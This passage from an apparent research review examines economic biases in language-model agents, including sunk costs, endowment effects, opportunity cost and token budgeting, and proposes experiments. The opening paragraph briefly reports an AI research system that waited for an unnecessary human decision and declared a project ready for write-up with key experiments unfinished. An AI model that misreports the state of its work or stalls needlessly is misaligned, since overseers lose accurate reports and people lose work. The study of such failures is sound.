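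The same system could also persist too long. When results were mediocre, it kept training with the same features, algorithm and settings until a person repeatedly told it to explore alternatives. After several failed attempts, it might stop and wait for an unnecessary human decision, which once wasted a night of computing time. At other times it declared a project ready for writing up although the key experiments were unfinished. A single bias towards continuing cannot explain all three behaviours.

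Sun and colleagues do not report how often any of these failures happened, so it is unclear from their account whether giving up too soon is more common than persisting too long. Their classification is also inconsistent. One table lists premature abandonment as visible to the system and fixable by adding a reviewing agent, while another lists it among the failures that are invisible and have no current fix. Their observations are still a reason not to judge a stopping method only by the tokens it saves, since a rule that ended every project after its first negative result would save many tokens but give up on some projects too soon.

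### Separating optimism from sunk costs

None of these five studies varied how much an agent had already spent while keeping its prospects the same. *BAGEN* comes closest, because it tells the model how many tokens it has used. But as that number rises within a run, the model also gets more evidence about how the task is going. On failed runs, models became more willing to answer "impossible" as they used more tokens. A sunk-cost effect would produce the opposite, but the mounting evidence of failure could have hidden such an effect.

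Editing the token counts alone would not solve this, because past spending helps predict future spending. In Warehouse, a formula that applied the average cost per turn so far to the remaining turns was often about as accurate as the models' forecasts. An agent that sees higher costs for earlier turns is therefore right to expect higher costs later.

A one-off charge avoids the problem. The researcher would save a coding task at a point where it was going badly, then run many fresh continuations from there to measure the true chance of success and the number of tokens needed to finish. New copies of the agent would then start from the same point. The researcher would tell each one that its current approach had required a non-refundable charge of 5,000 or 50,000 tokens (chosen at random) at the start, and that this charge would not recur or affect the remaining work. The researcher would raise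 the total budget by the same amount, so that every copy had the same number of tokens left.

Each copy could either continue or move to another task. Suppose continuing is worth 10 units and the other task 14, with tokens at 1 unit per thousand. An agent with a λ of 0.2, the penalty for quitting in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, would value switching at 13 after the small charge and at 4 after the large one. It would switch in the first case and stay in the second. The researcher would also ask for forecasts of success and cost, which would help to identify the reason for staying:

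| Forecasts | Choice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Equally hopeful after both charges, and too high | Stays equally often | Optimism |
| More hopeful after the large charge | Stays more often after the large charge | Sunk-cost effect through beliefs |
| Accurate after both charges | Stays more often after the large charge | Sunk-cost effect on the choice itself |
| Accurate after both charges | Stays equally often | Failure to act on the forecast or consider the other task |

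The forecasts should come from separate copies of the agent, because asking an agent whether its task can still succeed might be enough to make it stop.

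## Buying prices, selling prices and attachment to one's own answers

Holding a resource could also lead an agent to misjudge it, even if the agent spent nothing to get it. The agent might refuse to trade 20 spare tool calls for something more useful, or defend a draft answer that it would reject if another model had written it. In most tests of ownership in language models, the model puts prices on household objects, so these tests cover neither case.

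### The two standard tests

The valuation test compares owners' selling prices with non-owners' buying prices for the same object, as the mug experiments did.

The exchange test needs no prices. The experimenter gives each person one of two goods at random, such as a mug or a pen, and then offers to swap it for the other. If 60 percent of people prefer the mug and holding a good has no effect, 40 percent of the mug holders should swap and 60 percent of the pen holders. The two rates add up to 100 percent whatever people prefer. If only 15 and 25 percent swap, the total is 60 points short, so people are favoring whichever good they already have. (Some of the shortfall may only reflect the bother of swapping.)

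The main studies of language models use the valuation test, but they measure the gap differently. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, subtract one average from the other, in dollars:

gap = average selling price − average buying price

Malberg and colleagues instead apply the score from their escalation test to each pair of prices and then average the results:

score = (selling price − buying price) / the larger of the two

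Both formulas give positive values when the human effect is present, but they can disagree. Suppose a model would sell a mug for $2 and buy it for $4, and sell an umbrella for $15 and buy it for $12. The first formula gives +$0.50, because the umbrella's larger prices dominate the average. The second gives −0.5 for the mug and +0.2 for the umbrella, an average of −0.15.

### Models that sell for less than they would pay

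Tak and colleagues used small goods such as a ceramic mug, a notebook, a pen, a USB drive, a travel umbrella, a raffle ticket and a lunch bag, each with a short neutral description. In one prompt, they told the model that it had just received the new item and asked for the minimum price it would accept. In the other, they told the model that it did not own the item and asked for the maximum it would pay. The model had to answer with a single dollar price.

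Every model tested, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, had a lower average selling price than average buying price, the reverse of the human effect. Qwen3-4B's selling price was $5.17 and its buying price was $7.89, a gap of −$2.72, whereas the median seller in the Cornell mug market wanted about twice what the median buyer would pay.

The researchers also tested whether emotions change these prices, as they do in people. According to the human research they cite, sadness lowers selling prices and raises buying prices, while disgust lowers both. They induced each emotion in two ways, either by telling the model in the prompt to act as if it felt the emotion, or by adding a direction associated with the emotion to the model's activations. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

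| Emotion and method | Selling price | Buying price | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.17 | $7.89 | −$2.72 |
| Sadness, prompt | $4.45 | $7.44 | −$2.99 |
| Sadness, activations | $5.21 | $9.95 | −$4.74 |
| Disgust, prompt | $3.18 | $4.82 | −$1.64 |
| Disgust, activations | $4.12 | $10.14 | −$6.02 |

Only the disgust prompt moved both prices in the human direction, which was down. This narrowed the gap in dollars, but the selling price stayed about 34 percent below the buying price, as it was without any emotion. Changing the activations mainly raised buying prices, which widened the gap.

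### Earlier and broader tests

An early study seemed to find the human endowment effect in GPT-3.5. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) asked the model to imagine being a coin collector who found a rare coin two years ago and has found its only twin today. The coins are indistinguishable, and a museum asks for one. GPT-3.5 kept the coin found first in 37 of 40 trials, and people did so in 34 of 40. The model's most common explanation was sentimental value.

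The result is weak evidence of how a model values what it holds. The collector owns both coins, so the question compares a coin owned for a long time with one owned briefly, and keeping either costs the same. The prompt also gives the model a character who would plausibly be sentimental. Suri and colleagues did not use the ordinary price test because ChatGPT was reluctant to answer questions about money.

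Malberg and colleagues asked each of 20 models for the minimum it would accept for an asset it owned and the maximum it would pay for the same asset if it did not own it. The models chose each answer from a scale of 0 to 100 percent. GPT-4o's average score was only 0.06 from zero. A model would have a score of that size if it gave 60 percent for one price and 50 percent for the other in about a third of the tests, and equal prices in the rest. The endowment effect ranked 27th of the 30 biases by average score across all 20 models.

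Another of their tests is closer to an exchange. The model chooses between two options, and the researchers vary which one the prompt describes as the status quo. A model attached to what it already has would favor whichever option carries that label. GPT-4o scored −0.43, a clear preference for change, and the average across models was also strongly negative. But the scenarios cast the model as a manager with a decision to make, which may itself suggest that something needs to change.

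So the later price tests do not support the coin study. They find either little effect or the opposite one.

### What a reversed gap could mean

A language model with no attachment to its possessions should have equal buying and selling prices. If a mug is worth $6 to the model whether or not it owns one, it should sell for anything above $6 and buy for anything below. A lack of attachment therefore doesn't explain why models set selling prices below their buying prices.

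Learned facts about prices are a better explanation. A model's training text contains many shop prices for new mugs and many lower resale prices. The model may recall shop prices when asked what it would pay and resale prices when asked what it would accept. This would also help explain why Malberg and colleagues found so little effect, since their percentage scale makes the model less likely to recall a dollar price.

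This explanation would be easy to test. If it is right, the gap should disappear for a $10 bill, which has no separate resale price, and turn positive for tickets to a sold-out concert, which often resell for more than their original price. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler's tokens with a fixed cash value would be a useful control. A model that would pay more for such a token than it would sell it for would be misunderstanding the question or failing at simple arithmetic.

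The words "minimum" and "maximum" alone might cause the gap. Suppose a model estimates that the goods are worth between $5 and $8 on average. If it gives the low end of this range as its minimum selling price and the high end as its maximum buying price, it will sell for $5 and buy for $8, which is close to what Qwen3-4B did. An experimenter could avoid the words by naming a series of prices and asking the model to accept or refuse each one.

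Tak and colleagues also considered whether the model takes selling to mean getting rid of something unwanted. They tried two new selling prompts on Qwen3-4B. In one, the model had bought the item and now wanted to be rid of it. In the other, the item was an unexpected gift that somebody else had asked to buy. With no emotion induced, the average selling price was $3.84 for the unwanted item and $4.13 for the gift. The small difference is in the expected direction, but both prices are below the $5.17 from the original prompt. If the original prompt had suggested getting rid of the item, a willing buyer should have raised the price above $5.17. Tak and colleagues write that the gift version raised prices across the emotional conditions, but in their figures it lowered the price from $5.23 to $3.97 when sadness was induced through activations.

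They also suggest that training to be helpful makes models prefer fair prices to profitable ones. A single fair price would again make the buying and selling prices equal. The gap would be negative only if the model favored the other party, asking less than the object is worth when selling and offering more when buying.

A model may set a low selling price for reasons unrelated to ownership. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked six models how much money they would accept for inconveniences such as an hour's wait or a painful stimulus. For pain at half the tolerance threshold, four models started accepting at between €1 and €5, while GPT-4o required almost €150 and Mixtral refused every price offered. A model that accepts little for pain may also accept little for a mug. Measuring the effect of ownership therefore requires comparing a selling price with what the same model would choose if it did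 not own the object, as in the mug experiment that added a group of choosers.

### Whether the model holds anything

These tests also depend on whether a model that reads "you have just been given this item" owns anything in a relevant sense. The mug experiments used real mugs, which their owners could take home. The model receives nothing it can keep or use, and it loses nothing by naming a price that is too low. Its answer may be a guess about what a person would say or what the user expects.

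One of Qwen3's reasoning traces supports this concern. When asked whether it would prefer to receive $20 or $30, the model reasoned that it could not receive money and that "indifferent" was probably the correct answer. It then chose $30. The trace does not prove that this reasoning determined the choice, but it is a reason not to treat a stated price as the value of a possession.

A claim of ownership in the prompt may be too weak to create an endowment effect. Xiao and Yu's search agents likewise behaved much the same whether the prompt attributed earlier work to them or to another assistant. But an agent can possess some things in a stronger sense. If its software allows 60 searches instead of 40, it can do more, and a draft answer in its context can affect every later step.

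### Loss aversion as a cause

The usual explanation of the human endowment effect is loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to weigh more than an equal gain. Suppose gaining a mug is worth v to a person and losing one counts L times as much. Selling means losing the mug, so an owner asks for L × v. A buyer pays v if spending money feels like an ordinary exchange, or only v/L if it feels like a loss. The selling price should be between L and L² times the buying price. A standard estimate of L in people is 2.25, and in the mug experiment at Simon Fraser the median selling price was about 2.5 times the median buying price.

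For Qwen3-4B, the ratio of selling price to buying price was 0.66. Unequal weighting of gains and losses could produce this ratio only if L, the weight on losses relative to gains, were between 0.66 and 0.81, so that gains counted for more than losses. Tak and colleagues measured L separately by offering the model coin-flip gambles in which the gain and the loss each ranged from $5 to $14. When no emotion was induced, Qwen3 accepted roughly those gambles where the gain exceeded the loss, so L was close to 1. This lack of loss aversion can explain why the model didn't show the endowment effect seen in humans, but not why its selling price was lower than its buying price.

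In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) found one sign that models give gains more weight than losses. They asked models to rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. They treat the ratings as a measure of how a model values outcomes, not as evidence that it feels anything. When each amount had its own prompt, eight of nine models rated gains further from zero than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at about +50 on average, but losses of the same size at only about −26. The ninth model, Llama 3.1 70B, rated gains further from zero only for amounts above about £2.

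Training models to be agreeable does not seem to be the only cause. Marks and Vollberg found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 405B before any such training, though this result comes from an earlier data set with somewhat different prompts. They suggest the models may have learned the pattern from ordinary language, where positive emotion words are more common than negative ones.

GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 also rated all the amounts together in one prompt, which let them compare the amounts. Their ratings then rose almost in proportion to the amount, and the advantage for gains disappeared in GPT-5 nano and reversed in Kimi K2.5. In choices between gambles and sure amounts, the nine models had values of L between 0.88 and 1.59, which indicates at most weak loss aversion. The models' own ratings did not reliably predict these choices better than the amounts of money did.

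This makes the ratings a doubtful explanation of the reversed gap. Each price question requires the model to compare an object with money, so it is more like one of the choices than one of the isolated ratings. Tak and colleagues asked for buying and selling prices in separate prompts, however, which might have allowed the advantage for gains to affect both. Testing prices, ratings and choices in the same models would help to show whether the ratings explain the gap.

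Malberg and colleagues report an average loss-aversion score of 0.33 across 20 models, with 0.62 for GPT-4o and about zero for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These scores appear to contradict the low values of L, but the test, as they describe it, can count a model as loss-averse when it is choosing the option with the higher expected value. The model chooses between a sure gain and a gamble with equal chances of losing that amount or winning more than twice as much. They describe the gamble as more profitable on average, which is true only if the prize is more than three times the sure gain. With a sure $10 and a prize of $25, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 25 − 0.5 × 10 = $7.50, so an unbiased model takes the $10. Even with larger prizes, a preference for the sure gain could reflect a general dislike of risk.

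### Changing a first answer

An agent's own answer is a more realistic possession than an imaginary mug. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model is less willing to change its first answer when it can see that answer.

Kumaran and colleagues ran their main experiment on Gemma 3 12B, using 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two possible answers. After the model answered, a second prompt repeated the question and gave advice from a fictional language model with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100 percent. The researchers made this adviser agree, disagree or give no answer. In half of the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it. They also calculated the model's confidence in each option from the probabilities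 it gave to its possible replies, so they could record its initial confidence without leaving any trace of it in the conversation, which is impossible with people.

The model changed its answer in 32.5 percent of cases when that answer was hidden from it and in 13.1 percent when it was visible. When an adviser disagreed, the model changed 85.0 percent of hidden answers and 39.2 percent of visible ones. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer and changed about 12 percent of hidden ones, a figure inferred from the overall averages.

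Random variation could account for that 12 percent. Kumaran and colleagues sampled the model's replies, so a model that gives one answer 93.5 percent of the time and the other 6.5 percent will give different answers on two independent draws about 12 percent of the time (2 × 0.935 × 0.065). Showing the model its first answer may just remove this inconsistency.

The change in confidence is harder to explain that way. Seeing its first answer raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer was a single letter that added no information about the city. Without advice, the model's confidence was almost exactly right on average when its first answer was hidden, and 0.21 too high when the answer was visible.

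Simple copying does not explain everything either. In another experiment, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5 percent of these substituted answers but only 8.8 percent of its own visible answers. It was evidently still processing the question, though copying may still have influenced its answers to harder questions.

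### Why the attachment can look like good judgment

A model that favors its first answer does not always make worse judgments. Gemma also gave too much weight to criticism, and the two biases can offset each other. With two options, an unbiased model should switch when a disagreeing adviser is more likely to be right than the model is. A model that is 75 percent confident should keep its answer if the adviser is 70 percent accurate and switch if the adviser is 80 percent accurate.

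When Gemma could not see its answer, it switched far too easily. If an adviser with 60 percent accuracy disagreed, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 0.92. Even when the adviser was 50 percent accurate, no better than a coin toss, Gemma usually switched unless its confidence was above 0.77. On average, disagreement changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while agreement changed it by close to the right amount.

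The boost from seeing the answer partly cancelled this error. After an adviser disagreed, the model's final confidence in its first answer was 0.30 too low on average if the answer was hidden, but only 0.09 too high if it was visible. Removing the first answer from an agent's record could therefore make the agent worse at handling criticism. Correcting both errors would be better.

Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o and o1-preview were also less likely to change an answer when they could see it. The questions were short and factual, so it is unclear how far the results extend to an agent revising a program or a report. A draft that took an agent 40 steps to produce may contain evidence the agent cannot quickly recreate. If so, seeing the draft should make the agent more confident.

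### Ownership, confidence and familiarity

A model may favor its own answer for reasons other than ownership. It may have rated the answer as more likely to be correct from the start. It may also prefer the kind of wording it tends to produce, whoever wrote it, because that wording is familiar.

Kumaran and colleagues control for initial confidence by asking the same questions with the model's answer visible and hidden. But showing the answer both places it in the context and identifies it as the model's own, and this comparison alone cannot separate the effects of the two. A model might become just as confident in an answer it believed came from somebody else.

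Varying both the real author and the stated author would separate the explanations. The figures below are invented, and give the share of answers that a model keeps after reading the same criticism:

| Real author | Prompt says the model wrote it | Prompt says another model wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 80% | 77% |
| Another model | 63% | 60% |

Here the stated author makes a difference of 3 points, which would be the effect of ownership. The real author makes a difference of 17 points, which could come from familiar wording or from the model agreeing more with its own conclusions. To separate these two causes, the experimenter could use only pairs of answers that reach the same conclusion in different words. If the 17-point difference disappeared, agreement with the conclusion would have been the cause.

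Existing evidence suggests that the stated author has a small effect. Besides Xiao and Yu's result, two of Malberg and colleagues' tests come close to this question. In one, GPT-4o rated a proposal from a colleague either on its team or outside it, and scored only 0.05 in favor of its own team. In the other, the model read arguments against its proposal, either before or after deciding to go ahead, and said how many were relevant. A model that defended its past decisions would dismiss more arguments after deciding. GPT-4o's average score was 0.00. In both tests, though, the team or decision existed only in the prompt.

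The same distinctions matter when a model grades a set of answers that includes its own. If its answers are correct 80 percent of the time and another model's only 60 percent, it will often prefer its own even when it grades fairly. This preference is an error only if it persists when the answers are equally good, and it is an endowment effect only if it depends on the answers being the model's own.

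### An endowment test with compute

None of these tests uses tokens, tool calls or computing time as the traded good. A test that did would avoid several of their problems, because an agent can actually hold a budget, and extra tool calls have no familiar resale price.

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for each task it completes. The experimenter first runs many copies to measure what searches are worth, and finds that agents complete an average of 6 tasks with 40 searches and 7.5 with 60. The extra 20 searches are therefore worth 15 points. Every agent in the test sees these averages, so none has to guess, and makes its decision before starting work. The experimenter then assigns each agent to one of three roles:

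- **Seller:** it has 60 searches and can give up 20 of them for a payment in points.
- **Buyer:** it has 40 searches and some spare points, and can spend points on 20 more searches.
- **Chooser:** it has 40 searches and can take either 20 more or a payment in points.

Sellers and choosers both end up with either 60 searches or 40 searches plus the payment. The only difference is that sellers already have the extra 20 searches when they decide.

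The agents need a reason to state their true prices. One method is to have a seller name its minimum price, then draw an offer at random and make the sale at the offered price if it meets that minimum. Suppose the searches are worth 15 points to the seller, but it names 20. If the offer is 18, the seller keeps the searches and misses a gain of 3 points. Naming less than 15 can lead to a sale at a loss, so the best price to name is the true value. The same method works for buyers and choosers.

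Each pattern of average prices would suggest a different explanation:

| Seller | Chooser | Buyer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 15 | No bias |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | All overestimate what searches are worth |
| 20 | 15 | 15 | Endowment effect |
| 15 | 15 | 10 | Reluctance to spend points |
| 10 | 15 | 20 | The wording of the questions, or generosity to the other party |

An experimenter could also infer the prices from choices, which avoids the words "minimum" and "maximum". Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, took this approach with models acting as travel assistants. They estimated how much a model would pay for a feature from how its choices varied with the options on offer. In the compute test, sellers and choosers would accept or refuse a range of payments, and the experimenter would fit

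log-odds of ending with the searches = a + d × held − b × payment

where "held" is 1 for sellers and 0 for choosers. Holding the searches is then worth d/b points to the agent. If d is 0.6 and b is 0.12, it is worth 5 points, the same endowment effect as in the third row of the table.

An exchange version would give some agents 20 extra searches and others 50,000 extra tokens, then offer each agent the other budget in exchange for its own. As with the mugs and pens, the two swap rates should add up to 100 percent if ownership doesn't affect the choice. Every agent should have to state its choice, because an agent that ignores the offer keeps its budget but may not have considered swapping.

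Some copies should also answer the same questions hypothetically, with no change to their real budgets. If sellers ask for more than choosers only when the searches are real, actual possession matters, and we can learn little about it from the prices models put on imaginary mugs. If the gap is the same in both cases, the description of ownership may be causing it.

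## Compute and the alternatives an agent leaves out

An agent can misuse its tokens by overlooking what else they could do, even if it isn't attached to anything it has spent or holds. People often make this mistake with money. Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009), in *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, asked students whether they would buy a video for $14.99. When the other option was described only as not buying it, 75 percent chose the video. When they were reminded that not buying would leave $14.99 for other purchases, 55 percent did. The students already knew that unspent money can buy other things, so the reminder only made them think about it.

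There seems to be no published version of this test for language models. A researcher could tell a coding agent at the start that three other tasks are waiting, and later offer it a choice between continuing and stopping. For half of the copies, the option to stop would include a reminder that this leaves 20,000 tokens for the other tasks. Both groups must know about the queue from the start, because an agent that changed its mind on first learning of it would be acting sensibly.

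The main benchmarks of economic rationality also largely miss this error. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) lists 64 abilities that a rational agent should have. These include avoiding the sunk-cost fallacy and the endowment effect, but none of the abilities for an agent deciding alone concerns opportunity cost. *STEER* defines avoiding the sunk-cost fallacy as being able to walk away once future costs exceed expected future benefits. In the worked example, continuing had a future cost of 20 and an expected gain of 30, so an agent that continued would pass, even though a fresh approach was worth 25 units more. The agent would fail only if the question counted the forgone fresh approach as a cost of continuing.

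*STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up benchmark, comes closer. It includes questions about budgets and about dividing time between work and leisure, where each hour of leisure means giving up an hour's wage. But the questions are multiple-choice and lay out the trade-off, so they test whether a model can calculate with an alternative it is given, not whether it would identify one unprompted.

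### Alternatives missing from the prompt

The simplest reason for an agent to ignore an alternative is that it doesn't know the alternative exists. If a coding agent's prompt contains only one bug report and a token limit, the agent cannot tell whether a hundred other bugs are waiting. Given what it knows, it has no reason to save tokens and can sensibly use all of them on that bug. The system's designer has neglected the opportunity cost, as has the designer of a maze without a quit action.

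An agent may not use an alternative even when it is listed. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a budget and a set of tools with stated prices. A keyword search cost 18 units, reading a document 22, and a deep-research tool 260. In 115 of the 304 tasks, only the deep-research tool could reach the answer. GPT-5.4 never used it on these tasks and gave up on 45 of them for lack of evidence.

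The budget does not explain this. When Wu and colleagues raised it from below the cost of the deep-research route to above it, GPT-5.4 took that route in only 3 percent of cases, up from none. An agent cannot know in advance that a cheap search will fail, but once it has reported that it has too little evidence, it has at least a reason to consider a search tool that is still within its budget.

Other models made the opposite mistake. On tasks where a cheap search was enough, Sonnet exceeded the budget 74 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99 percent. Across all tasks, the three models that worked with the priced tools looked at the necessary evidence and answered correctly within budget 3.9 to 24.0 percent of the time.

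### Costs that nobody states

An agent may know every option but not what one of them costs. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, trained six small models to notice this. Each problem asked whether to act on a possible event, such as a student dropping out. If acting needlessly costs c₁, failing to act when necessary costs c₂, and p is the probability of the event, the model should act when

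p ≥ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

If unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, the college should offer support whenever the chance of dropping out is above about 9 percent. In half of the problems, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In those problems, the model had to name what was missing and decline to decide.

With a plain prompt, the models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 11 to 43 percent of problems. Fine-tuning on short answers raised this to 85 percent for Gemma 4 E2B and to between 93 and 99.7 percent for the other five.

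The low starting scores reflect more than a failure to notice gaps. Half of the problems were complete, so a model that always answered "nothing is missing" would have scored about 50 percent. A model that scored 11 percent must also have misjudged most of the complete problems. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how to use the four answer labels.

The fine-tuned models were less reliable at making the decision. On complete problems, they chose the wrong action given the probability they had stated 12 to 27 percent of the time. Yamin and colleagues got better results by splitting the work between two models, one to check for missing costs and one to decide. For five of the six models, this got both parts right in 88 to 99 percent of problems.

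Training of this kind would need to go further to teach opportunity cost. In one example, the irrelevant sentence says that supporting the student takes about 45 minutes. The benchmark correctly treats this as insufficient to settle the decision, because 45 minutes is not a price. But an adviser who could help another student in that time should count the forgone help as an opportunity cost. A model trained only on these problems learns to ask for a missing price, but not to work out an opportunity cost from the other uses of the time.

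### Outcomes the agent never sees

Even an agent that considers every option can keep misjudging one it never tries. Suppose its current method succeeds 40 percent of the time, and it believes another method would succeed 30 percent of the time when the true rate is 60 percent. If it always picks the method that looks better, it will never try the other one and so never correct its estimate.

Psychologists study forgone alternatives with bandit tasks, in which a person or program repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. Normally the chooser sees only the reward of the option it picked. In some versions, after each choice, it also sees the reward the other option would have given, which is the opportunity cost of that choice.

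Showing a language model information about the alternatives may not be enough to stop it from favoring the option it chose. In *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) found that models learned more from good surprises than from bad ones about the option they had chosen. The pattern reversed for the option they had not chosen. Both tendencies make the chosen option look better. The asymmetry disappeared when nothing in the task implied that the model had made the choice.

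A calculation with invented learning rates shows how far such a bias could go. Suppose two options each pay 1 point half of the time and nothing otherwise, and the agent sees the results of both. After each result, it moves its estimate for that option 30 percent of the way towards the new reward if the result favors its choice, and 10 percent if it does not. Its estimate for the option it keeps choosing settles around 0.75 and its estimate for the other around 0.25, so it concludes that it chose well, although both options pay 0.5 points on average.

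This resembles attachment to a past choice more than neglect of an alternative. Xiao and Yu's search agents, by contrast, showed no ownership effect. Choosing repeatedly and seeing the results may create a stronger sense of authorship than a label on notes does, but no one appears to have compared the two directly.

Software agents have an advantage over people here, because an operator can save a task partway through and run one copy on each path. The second copy also uses tokens, so the operator has to decide whether the information is worth the extra tokens.

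### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the standard answer to that question in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). A computation is worth the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of thinking:

value of a computation = expected value of the choice made afterwards − value of the choice the agent would make now − cost of the computation

For a language-model agent, the cost is the number of tokens multiplied by their shadow price.

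Suppose an agent has two possible fixes for a bug and may submit only one. Fix A has a 60 percent chance of being right and fix B a 30 percent chance. They cannot both be right, and a working fix is worth 100 units. Submitting A now has an expected value of 60 units. A test that takes 5,000 tokens would show which fix works, if either does, raising the expected value to 90 units. At 1 unit per thousand tokens, the test has a net value of 90 − 60 − 5 = 25 units. At more than 6 units per thousand tokens, the agent should submit A without testing.

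A weaker test might change the estimate for A to either 50 or 70 percent and give no information about B. The agent would submit A in both cases, so the test cannot improve the choice and its value is −5 units. An agent wastes tokens when its thinking makes it more certain without changing what it does.

### Paying for information

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) used a game of hidden prizes to test whether models make this trade-off well. Eight models each had to choose one of several baskets containing different numbers of each prize. The model knew what each prize was worth, but not how many of each a basket held. It could reveal as many of these counts as it liked before choosing, losing 2 points for each one.

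Choosing at random earned an average of 150 points, and playing optimally earned 183.64. People averaged 160.91, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well, with 162.70 and 163.03. GPT-4o Mini earned only 142.95, less than random choice, because it paid to reveal too many cells. It tended to reveal them in multiples of five, as if uncovering whole rows or columns. In the largest version of the game, revealing the whole grid cost 50 points, more than the average difference between random and optimal play.

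GPT-3.5 Turbo usually chose without revealing any cells and earned 146.50. An agent that reveals no cells may be failing to compare a cell's value with its price, and so may an agent that reveals all of them.

Skipping information is sometimes right. In some rounds, the game offered the basket with the most prizes in total as a default. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku accepted it every time and earned 179.54 points, well above what they earned by investigating for themselves. But good judgment doesn't explain why they accepted it, since models also followed an early suggestion of a randomly chosen basket far more often than people did, and earned less than people in those rounds.

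These models are old, and *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026), the published version of the study, reports that recent reasoning models sometimes respond to nudges about as much as people do, but inconsistently and with much more computation. The game charges for revealing cells but not for thinking, so a model could score well and still spend more on its reasoning than the better basket was worth.

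### One budget, two tasks

When tasks share a budget, the cost of thinking about one of them depends on the other. Suppose that an agent has 60,000 tokens for two tasks, worth 100 and 60 units. Each succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−t/20), where t is the number of tokens it receives, in thousands. If a and b are the amounts for the two tasks, the expected value is

100(1 − exp(−a/20)) + 60(1 − exp(−b/20)), with a + b = 60

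At the best split, another thousand tokens would add the same value to either task, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving tokens from one to the other. That condition is

5 exp(−a/20) = 3 exp(−b/20)

which gives a − b = 20 ln(5/3), or about 10.2. The first task should therefore get about 35,000 tokens and the second about 25,000. The shadow price at that point is about 0.86 units per thousand tokens.

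| Tokens for the 100-unit task | Tokens for the 60-unit task | Expected value | Gain rate per extra thousand, 100-unit task | Gain rate per extra thousand, 60-unit task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 115.4 | 0.41 | 1.82 |
| 35,100 | 24,900 | 125.4 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 124.3 | 1.12 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 94.4 | 3.03 | 0.25 |

An agent that puts 50,000 tokens into the more valuable task loses 10 units compared with the best split. At that point the task is still worth 0.41 units for another thousand tokens, so the agent sees progress and has no obvious reason to stop. Its mistake is visible only from the other task, where the same tokens would earn more than four times as much. (The marginal value theorem uses the same comparison to say when a forager should leave a patch.)

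An equal split loses only about 1 unit here, because every task makes steady progress from its first token. Reasoning often doesn't progress so steadily. In *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a small mathematics model almost never solved a problem with very short answers. Its success rate rose quickly once answers passed a certain length, then levelled off and could fall. If two tasks each need 40,000 tokens and the agent has 60,000, it will solve neither by splitting its tokens equally, but it can solve one by concentrating on it.

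Wan and colleagues describe this curve with a threshold τ, below which tokens achieve nothing. After t tokens, the value of the work on a problem is

α(t − τ) exp(−β(t − τ)) for t ≥ τ, and 0 before that

where α sets how fast the value rises after the threshold and β how soon it flattens. The best allocation gives each problem tokens until the gain from one more equals the shadow price. A problem whose total value does not cover the price of all its tokens, including those before the threshold, gets none. They call this rational abandonment.

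The same reasoning shows why an agent can be right to finish work that it should not have started. Take a problem with τ = 10, α = 2 and β = 0.1, with tokens in thousands and a shadow price of 0.5. The best amount to spend is about 15.6, which produces 6.4 units of value from tokens worth 7.8, so the agent should skip the problem. But if it has already spent the first 10, the remaining 5.6 are worth only 2.8 and still produce 6.4, so it should continue. An observer who knew that the problem was not worth starting might mistake this persistence for a sunk-cost effect.

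The flat start also makes it risky for an agent to value its thinking one step at a time. The next thousand tokens on a new problem may achieve nothing by themselves, so an agent that looked only that far ahead would never begin work on it.

Wan and colleagues train a separate small model to predict each problem's threshold from its text. Their program then adjusts the shadow price until the total demand for tokens fits the budget. When tokens were scarce, this gave up to three times the accuracy of an equal split. The result shows how much good allocation can improve accuracy, but the reasoning model did not make the allocation. The method also gives every problem the same α and β, so it distinguishes problems only by their predicted length.

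### How well models divide a budget themselves

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested in *R³-Bench* whether models could divide a shared budget among problems themselves. They gave each model six problems at once, in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with three easy, two medium and one hard problem in random order. The budget was either 20 or 80 percent of what the model had used without a limit. In one setting the model wrote a single long answer, and in the other it worked as an agent with tools and a running count of its remaining actions.

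The researchers also ran every problem separately at several budget levels, five times per level. They calculated which division of the same total budget would have solved the most problems, and called this the oracle. Across 72 combinations of model, setting, budget and subject, the oracle beat the model's own division in 71 and tied in one. Without tools, the average gap was 1.16 problems out of six. In a smaller check, having the other five problems in the prompt had little effect on most scores, so the length of the prompt probably does not explain the gap.

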